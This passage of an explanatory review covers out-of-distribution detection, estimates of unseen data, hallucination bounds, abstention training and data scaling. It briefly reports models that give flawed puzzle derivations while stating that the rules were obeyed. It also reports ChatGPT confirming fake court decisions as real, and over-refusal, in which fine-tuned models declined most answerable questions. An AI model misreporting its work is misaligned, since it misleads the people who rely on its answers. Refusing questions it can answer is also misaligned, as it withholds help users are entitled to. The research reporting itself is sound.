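log p(x) = −(d/2) · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2, with d = 3,072,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is nearly always close to 3,072, and samples lie at a distance of about 55. The log-density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats lower than at the origin. (One nat is a factor of e, about 2.7.)

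Samples lie far from the origin because there is so little volume near it. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹. Moving inwards from radius 55.4 to radius 50 raises the density by a factor of about e²⁸⁶ but shrinks the shell by a factor of about e³¹⁶, so a sample is about ten trillion times less likely to fall near radius 50 than near 55.4. If the origin stands for a uniform grey picture, that picture has a higher density than any genuine sample, and any density threshold low enough to accept genuine samples would accept it too.

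In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. It flags a batch of M inputs if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training set. The researchers set ε so that about 99 per cent of batches drawn from held-out familiar data pass. An unusually high likelihood now counts against an input as much as an unusually low one, so the grey picture, 1,536 nats off the average, fails at once.

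With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images and only 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 batches. With batches of two, it flagged 42 per cent of the house-number batches. A hospital could test a day's slides from a new scanner together, but a self-driving car has to respond to the single object in front of it. The test can also miss an unusual input that is batched with ordinary ones.

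Larger batches do not always help. A model trained on portraits of celebrities gave CIFAR-10 pictures almost the same likelihoods as portraits, so a test of average likelihood cannot tell them apart. Another type of model, trained on pictures of clothing, flagged only about 1 per cent of batches containing 25 pictures of letters.

### Whether the model is at fault

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that any test that reduces a single input to one score fails on some kinds of unfamiliar input, even with a perfect model of the familiar data. For example, some points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian can be reflected so that all the points lie in two opposite quadrants. This leaves half the plane empty, but every point is as far from the origin as before and so has the same density under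 the original Gaussian. A test based on density can therefore do no better than chance at telling the new points from the old. Any claim about how good a detector is must specify which unfamiliar inputs it should detect.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the typicality explanation, which treats pictures of house numbers as possible but extremely rare draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They think it more reasonable that no number of draws would ever produce one. The true density of a house number would then be zero, and the high density that Glow assigns it would be an error.

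Such an error can be tiny. In their example, there are a million equally likely familiar pictures and 100 unfamiliar ones. A model wrongly gives one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the unfamiliar pictures, split equally among them. Each unfamiliar picture then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly higher than the 0.9999 in a million for each familiar one. The model's loss on familiar pictures rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156. Its samples would also look fine, because it would generate an unfamiliar picture only once in 10,000 attempts. Smooth pictures, such as house numbers, may well form a small group of this kind, since far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one.

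Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a reason why even a perfect model could fail. If the inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under the model P_θ is

−KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q).

The first term measures how badly the model fits Q, which is what a detector should measure. The second is the entropy of Q, roughly how varied the inputs are, and it does not depend on the model. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, halving the spread of the data gives a misfit of 977 nats but lowers the entropy by 2,129 nats, so the unfamiliar data score 1,152 nats higher.

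This does not refute Zhang and colleagues. If the true distribution never produced house numbers and the model matched it perfectly, the model's misfit to the house numbers would be infinite and they would score infinitely badly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may therefore be part of the problem. The two accounts combine well. A real model leaves some density where there should be none, and simple pictures each get a large share of it because there are so few of them. But nobody can test the assumption that CIFAR-10's distribution excludes house numbers.

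One remedy is to train a second model r on pictures in general and score each input by the log ratio, log p(x) − log r(x). A plain picture scores well under both models, so it gains no advantage, and the entropy term cancels on average. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is the principled method, not just a fix. But someone has to choose r, which amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

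Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that, without such a guess about the unfamiliar data, a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian centred on 0, the unfamiliar data follow the same curve centred on 2, and the detector flags points with low density. The correct model gives −2 and 2 the same density, although almost all the unfamiliar data lie to the right of 0. A badly wrong model with its peak far to the left gives lower density the further right a point lies, which is the best possible ranking. The AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) is about 0.86 for the correct model and 0.92 for the wrong one. The researchers saw the same effect with features of real photographs, where detection improved steadily as they made the density model worse.

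### Detectors built on classifiers

Many detectors dispense with densities and reuse a classifier that engineers have trained for its ordinary job. Let f_k(x) be the classifier's raw score for class k. The simplest detector takes the highest softmax probability,

max over k of exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)),

and flags the input if this is low. The softmax depends only on differences between scores. With two classes, raw scores of 1 and 5 give a confidence of 98 per cent, and so do scores of 11 and 15, although in the first case the picture matched neither class well.

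The energy score keeps that information. It is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)),

and a high value is suspicious. The two cases now differ, with energies of about −5 and −15. However, an unfamiliar input can also produce a high raw score. A network that has learned to tell cars from trucks needs only the features that separate them, and if a dog happens to have the truck's features, the network will label it a truck with high confidence and low energy.

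Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures passed. On average, over 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures also passed, whether the score was softmax confidence, energy or either of two closely related scores. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 40 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it would catch 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, so people would soon stop paying attention to the detector.

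Familiar pictures can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should divide its confidence among them. When researchers compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUC was about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

A third kind of detector measures distance in feature space. With e(x) for the features in the network's last hidden layer, μ_k for their average over class k and Σ for their covariance, the Mahalanobis score is

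min over k of (e(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_k).

An input may be unlike the training data if its features are far from those of every training class. Measuring this distance works only if the network has learned features that set the unfamiliar input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training, and their features overlapped. The AUC for detecting the dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

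To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, researchers trained a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar examples to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. Its error was still over 5 per cent with features from the largest network tested, which had been trained on an internet-scale collection of images. Real detectors did worse because they had no information about which features to use. Using the unfamiliar data to choose the most useful features raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average, but features that were good for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

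### What the detectors measure

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods measure the wrong things. Softmax confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known label to give, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. They also argue that the usual improvements don't fix this.

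One such improvement, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of sample outliers. In one test it improved detection of most unfamiliar classes but not of handwritten digits, which looked too different from the samples. It also lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than ten percentage points, because the network had learned to give low confidence to too many inputs. Adding an "unknown" class has a similar weakness. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of the unknown. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

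Another approach, used in ensembles, measures how much several plausible networks disagree about an input. With more training data, the networks disagree less because the data determine their parameters more closely. Disagreement then becomes a weaker sign of unfamiliar inputs, even though such inputs still occur. In a small experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse.

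The argument is convincing for new classes that resemble old ones. For safety, though, engineers often need to know whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, rather than whether the input is unlike the training data. If a car drove well at night, a detector that flagged every night-time picture would be a nuisance. Low confidence is reasonable evidence of a wrong answer, even when the input is familiar. The drift towards a constant prediction that Kang, Setlur and colleagues found also suggests that confidence often falls on very unfamiliar inputs. The dangerous case is a wrong answer with high confidence, such as the dog labelled a truck.

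### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. For a rule h, let R_in be its error rate on familiar inputs, R_out the share of unfamiliar inputs it fails to flag, and π the share of inputs in use that are unfamiliar. They proved that learning is possible only if

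min over h of [(1 − π)R_in(h) + πR_out(h)] = (1 − π) · min over h of R_in(h) + π · min over h of R_out(h).

The right-hand side may use a different rule for each term, so the condition requires a single rule that is best at both accepting familiar inputs and flagging unfamiliar ones. No such rule exists when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and flagging everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But every rule makes errors on one kind or the other between 0.5 and 1, and the lowest achievable error is 25 per cent.

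Even without overlap, the requirements are severe. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the longer successor to *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proves this for a simple case with one familiar class and finitely many possible inputs. Detection is then learnable exactly when the family of rules available to the learner contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. The learner can succeed by memorising the inputs it has seen and flagging all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate equals the missing mass, which shrinks as the training set grows. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but it is so large that this learner would flag practically every new picture. A useful detector has to accept pictures it has never seen, which requires assumptions about which differences matter.

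These are worst-case results, in which the detector must handle every unfamiliar distribution the setting allows. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the standard by letting the number of examples needed vary from case to case, rather than requiring one number that is enough for all cases. Several of the negative results then become positive. This fits practice better, since detectors often do well on particular benchmarks, but an engineer who does not know which case applies still cannot tell how much data is enough.

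### Language models beyond their knowledge and ability

For a chatbot trained on much of the web, declining questions it would otherwise answer wrongly matters more than detecting questions unlike its training data. Such detection is seldom useful because the model may answer a strange question correctly and fail on a puzzle written in ordinary words.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether models recognise questions beyond their training data. They asked open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters about events from August to December 2025, which none of the models could have learned about in training. Ordinary chat models declined to answer 24.5 per cent of the questions. Versions trained further to reason step by step through reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) declined 16.7 per cent, and versions that had learned from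 a stronger reasoning model declined 8.2 per cent.

Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning declined more of the questions from after their training period (77.4 per cent), but they also declined 73.6 per cent of questions from 2023, which fell within it. Their refusals evidently had little to do with what they could answer. The cut-off date is a rough guide to what a model knows, because the ordinary chat models got only about 6 per cent of the 2023 questions right. Exact-match scoring understates what they knew, but models this small should probably have declined many of the older questions as well.

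In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ability rather than knowledge. Their main task was a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, which gets harder with more numbers. Five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, almost never gave up on their own, even as their error rates rose. The most common failure was a plausible derivation with a hidden mistake, such as using a number twice and then stating that the solution obeyed the rules.

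Telling models to admit when they could not solve a puzzle helped some of them but not gpt-oss-120b. A puzzle counted as solvable for Qwen3-32B if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts. In 20 per cent of cases the model answered a puzzle it could not reliably solve, and in 3.4 per cent it declined one it could. Among the hardest puzzles, it declined only about 30 per cent of those it should have.

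Part of the cause is how developers score answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of success earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They also cite a study of short factual questions in which every model tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. A model that always answers is also bound to get some rare facts wrong.

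Guan and colleagues changed the scoring to +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of success scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is better than declining only when p exceeds one half. The new reward alone did not help the smaller of their two models, which declined so rarely that it almost never received the reward for doing so. The researchers therefore took each failed attempt, replaced its final answer with an admission of failure and a short summary of progress, and added the result to the training data. The table shows accuracy and the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Training used only the number puzzle.

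| Model and task | Accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers among unsolved puzzles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number puzzle | 59.7% → 61.0% | 65.5% → 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9% → 46.3% | 89.4% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, number puzzle | 63.3% → 67.3% | 78.6% → 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8% → 44.9% | 80.5% → 36.0% |

The method also transferred to GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, but its wrong answers fell from about 40 to 23 per cent of the total, as inferred from a combined score that gives half a point for declining to answer. In contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning on the number puzzle raised the share of unsolved puzzles to which this model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to 99 per cent.

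The choice of reward can therefore make language models much better or much worse at abstaining. These tests do not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may already do better. However, Hu and colleagues describe a remaining dilemma. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can lead it to withhold things it does know, while training only on correct answers encourages guessing. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on a fixed collection of correct solutions and suitable refusals, it did well on the number puzzle but declined about 95 per cent of Sudokus and solved none.

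Even the better method was much less effective on Sudoku, where both models still gave wrong answers to more than a third of the puzzles they failed to solve. Models learn when to decline from examples of their own failures, and this learning also becomes less reliable on tasks outside their training.

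## How much data rare cases need

How often a system should decline depends on how many of the cases it meets were absent from its training data. Suppose that cases come in many kinds and that kind i turns up with probability pᵢ. After n independent examples, that kind is still absent with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of an absent kind, is therefore on average

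Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

A kind of case that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 examples. Missing one such kind hardly matters, but if a long tail of 100 of them makes up a tenth of all cases, about 37 will be absent, and the system will meet one of those in nearly 4 per cent of cases. Text from the web has a much longer tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that most of the knowledge in web text appears infrequently. It reports that larger models have improved on average but still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts.

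### Estimating what the data leave out

The formula requires the probabilities pᵢ, which nobody knows. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only counts:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of examples).

Suppose a roadside camera records 20 animals: eight deer, five dogs, three foxes, a badger, a goat, a peacock and a tortoise. Four kinds appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next animal will be of a kind not yet recorded is 4/20, or 20 per cent.

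This works because each of the 20 records can be treated as the next sighting and compared with the other 19. Those 19 include the same kind of animal for every deer, dog and fox, but not for the badger, goat, peacock or tortoise. Four of the 20 animals were therefore new to the rest of the sample, and the next animal should be new about as often. The expected share of single sightings is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the formula for the missing mass with n − 1 in place of n.

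The estimate doesn't identify which animals are missing, and it depends on how finely the camera's software classifies animals. If the software recorded only "deer", "dog" and "other", nothing would appear once and the estimate would be zero. The estimate also applies only to the same road, because a distribution shift can make any of the missing kinds common.

How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on the shape of the tail. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, restate a classic result for this case. With m examples, the share that appear exactly once falls in proportion to

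m^(1/α − 1).

The measured α was 1.5 for a collection of computer programs and 1.114 for a collection of short stories. Halving the share of single appearances would take 8 times as much data for the programs but nearly 900 times as much for the stories, because larger samples of stories keep adding new rare words.

Cao and colleagues then looked for the effect in real models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A model that happens to write a rare word was trained on few examples of what follows it, so its text can drift into incoherence. Larger models drifted clearly less when writing programs, but hardly less when writing stories or encyclopaedia articles, roughly as expected from the tails. Three collections of text are too few to establish the relationship, and facts may have a different α from words.

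### Facts that follow no rule

A model can learn to spell a word it has never seen because spelling has patterns, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used the Good–Turing estimate to calculate how many false statements about such arbitrary facts to expect from a base model, one trained only to predict the next word. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

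Kalai and colleagues use the model as a checker that classifies a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the checker's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, minus small corrections. Where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the checker must often be wrong, so the model must often make false statements.

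For arbitrary facts, this leads to a bound based on the singleton rate s, the share of the N training examples that answer a question no other example answers. If each question has w possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take 100 million examples about birthdays, 20 per cent of which are singletons. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18.0 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some perfectly calibrated method gets it down to 20.1 per cent or less, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be. With only a million examples, the third term is larger and the guarantee falls to about 8 per cent.

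By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 per cent of new questions concern people whose birthdays are absent from the training data. The training text usually gives a date, so a model that imitates it will also give one. For these people all 365 dates are equally plausible, so the model's answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes calibration, which is the assumption a developer can usefully give up. A calibrated model gives its more probable answers, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training text. Next-word training pushes the difference between these two probabilities, δ, towards zero, because otherwise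 rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated, since the training text usually does give an answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid it by declining any question it can't answer with them.

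The singleton rate does not explain every false statement. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times. But they often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in several places on the web. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that choose each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) based on the item before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It did not reach 100 per cent partly because calibration got worse as singletons became more common, which the bound allows for.

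They then deliberately worsened models' calibration by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples. The extra copies made the models overconfident about facts they had seen and left less probability for invented ones. False statements fell by up to 40 per cent while accuracy held steady, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This result counts against the standard practice of removing duplicates from training data.

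The best possible method in the theorem remembers a fact after one appearance, but real networks need more. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training text of models with 360 million parameters. It reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose quickly over roughly the first 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. These models are tiny by current standards, but if larger ones behave at all similarly, many facts that appear ten or fifty times are at risk of not being learned reliably, as are those that appear only once.

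Whether a model learns a fact depends only partly on how often the fact appears in its training data. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn during training, recorded models that learned some facts with ten or fewer mentions and forgot some with over a thousand. Frequency also affects how a model stores facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that a relation such as country to capital is more likely to take a simple, linear form inside the model when the two names often appear together in the training text.

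### Declining and looking things up

The best-known harm from such falsehoods came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court case in which an injured airline passenger's lawyers relied on several fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that fake decisions waste the time of the court and the other side, and can deprive the client of arguments based on real ones. Missing facts may not have been the main cause, because the lawyers wanted precedents for a particular argument and there may have been none.

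ChatGPT had already had training beyond next-word prediction, so the theorem no longer implied that it had to guess. Kalai and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, blame right-or-wrong scoring for such guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

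They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows the share of all questions each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The shares of incorrect answers are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

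| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For most purposes, the second version of each model is clearly better, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the model's expected score only when its probability of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. When the question stated the rule, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and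 colleagues acknowledge one weakness of the proposal, which is that people seldom tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

A model with a search engine can also find a birthday that appears on a single web page, even if it did not memorize that page in training. Search does not help with unpublished birthdays, and the model still has to detect when a search is needed. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although it was instructed to answer only if it knew.

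### When a new statement is true

One might hope to avoid false statements by giving up calibration, or by collecting enough data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined both hopes in May 2026. They call the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data its innovation rate. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that U possible statements are absent from the training data, and that each absent statement is equally likely to be true. Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ (here a chosen risk of failure, not miscalibration),

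rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

If K is a million, U is a billion and δ is 5 per cent, at least 98 per cent of a model's new statements are false. The formula does not include the model's calibration or the size of the training set. An earlier bound under the same assumptions weakened as the data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. More data can still help by reducing how often a model has to produce a new statement.

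The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly state that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each of these has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of being true, a model that draws on them will make, on average, between one discovery for every four errors and one for every error.

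Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that increasing the share of singletons, facts that appeared only once, led to more discoveries in both fields. A developer who removed every singleton to prevent false statements might therefore get a less inventive model. For scientific work, it may be better to keep singletons and check the output, which is practical for a chemical formula that a laboratory can test but not for an unpublished birthday.

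### Rare things in pictures

Birthdays are an extreme case because no other fact helps to predict them. A picture of a rare bird has much in common with pictures of other birds, so image models might need fewer examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this is true for 10 versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, and 24 models that generate pictures from text.

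The researchers collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 standard tests. They then counted how often each concept appeared in five training sets of up to 400 million pictures. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it there. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency).

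Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore goes with the same gain. If b were 10 percentage points, increasing the number of pictures from 100 by 900 would add 10 points. The next 10 points would take 9,000 more pictures, and the 10 after that would take another 90,000. Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the training set is more likely to contain near-copies of those test pictures. The researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained only on artificial pictures and captions. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on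 it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though the gap seemed to narrow for larger models.

This is strong evidence that frequency predicts accuracy, but it comes from comparing different concepts, not from adding pictures of the same concept. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize, since telling a wormsnake from other small brown snakes requires finer distinctions than telling a cat from a car. Part of the slope could reflect that difficulty. If so, collecting more pictures of wormsnakes would help less than you would expect from the line, or cleverer training might help more.

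Later studies extended the finding to combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that the separate frequencies of two objects predict how well CLIP handles them together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used artificial images of paired concepts and measured how much more often each pair occurs in the training captions than expected by chance. Average accuracy correlated almost perfectly with this measure (0.99) and differed by 18 percentage points between the ends of the measure's range. A common object in an unusual pairing is therefore also a rare case, and there are far more possible pairs than objects.

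*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that very large data sets help much more with scenes that are rare on the web than with common objects. It compares training sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs at equal amounts of computation. For the largest model and longest training, accuracy on the common objects in ImageNet was 70.4, 74.4 and 75.1 per cent, so the last tenfold increase added less than a point. On a task based on photographs from homes around the world, the scores were 35.4, 40.9 and 46.3 per cent, a gain that an engineer would have missed by stopping data collection when ImageNet accuracy levelled off.

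### Scaling laws and a child's hundred million words

For language models, researchers usually describe the effect of more data with a scaling law for the average next-word loss. If D is the number of training tokens,

L(D) = E + A/D^α.

E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measured an α of 0.23 to 0.24. At these values, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 19 times as much data.

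The scaling law describes average loss, which rare facts barely affect. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a date that a model can only guess, giving each of 365 days equal probability. Its loss on those tokens is ln 365, or about 5.9. Learning all of those dates would lower the average loss by only about 0.0006. A smooth scaling curve is therefore compatible with almost any performance on rare facts.

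People seem to learn from far less data. A child encounters very roughly 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways, because a child also sees and touches things, asks questions and gets answers, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. But blind children also learn to speak well, so sight can't account for most of the difference. The model also learns much that no child does, including dozens of languages and the contents of many reference works. The human advantage largely disappears for arbitrary facts, because a person who has never come across someone's birthday can't work it out either. The comparison is most informative for grammar and reasoning, where a child evidently learns more about the general rules from each sentence.

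Kim and colleagues asked how much more a network could learn from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, close to the child's total. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the network, but the network eventually starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. The lowest loss this approach reached was about 3.75, which is like choosing between 43 equally likely tokens.

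A much stronger penalty on large connection strengths, up to 30 times the usual one, prevented this. Loss then fell steadily with size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better. With unlimited networks of unlimited size, the estimated limit was 3.17, which corresponds to choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This limit is an extrapolation, but averaging five networks that the researchers did train had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text. One explanation they cite is that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

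The gains also appeared in a more practical test. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and used together, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent.

A fivefold gain is valuable but far smaller than a factor of 100,000. It also comes from making better use of the patterns in the text. Training on the same text 16 times, as some of these networks did, may help a network memorize the singletons, but it doesn't change the missing mass.

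Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pretraining has been growing fourfold a year. At those rates, five years would bring 16 per cent more text and about 1,000 times more computation. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The central estimate is 20 times the amount used to train Llama 3. If the exponent from the small experiments held at that scale, training on all 300 trillion tokens would only about halve the reducible loss.

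### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write training text. In the simplest version, Kim and colleagues had a network with 300 million parameters generate text without a prompt, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new network of the same size from scratch. The new network did much better than the first, and about as well as the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The generated text contained no new facts. Its benefit probably resembles that of averaging, because the second network combines what the first one learned with what it learns itself.

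Repeating the process without the original text can do the opposite, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose a fact appears once among n training examples, and an ideal model reproduces the frequencies exactly. The fact will be absent from n new examples generated by this model with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37 per cent, and a model trained only on those examples can't recover it. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, the chance that the fact has disappeared reaches 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten. A fact that appeared 100 times would almost certainly survive those rounds. Rare facts therefore disappear first, while typical text still looks normal.

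Cao and colleagues explain that, in practice, developers commonly suppress improbable words when a model generates text, because this makes the text more coherent, though less varied. A rare but correct continuation may then never appear, however much text the model produces.

Keeping the original data in every round prevents facts from being lost in this way, and Kim and colleagues credit this mixture with avoiding collapse. Generated data can add real information when something outside the model checks them, such as a program that runs the code, a proof checker or a physics simulator for driving. Developers can also request extra examples of a known rare concept, which may reduce the imbalance that Udandarao and colleagues found. They can do this for the wormsnake because it is on a list. For an unlisted kind, they can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict roughly how often one will turn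 up, but they can't use it to work out what to ask the model to write about.

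## Whether larger models and reasoning at run time close the gap

Collecting examples of rare cases would matter less if a model could work out what to do when it encountered one. Larger models might manage this because they have learned from more varied data. They can also reason at run time, writing out intermediate steps, trying different approaches and correcting mistakes before they answer. If scale and reasoning are enough, the limits in the earlier sections apply mainly to small networks that have to answer at once.

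### Accuracy on the line

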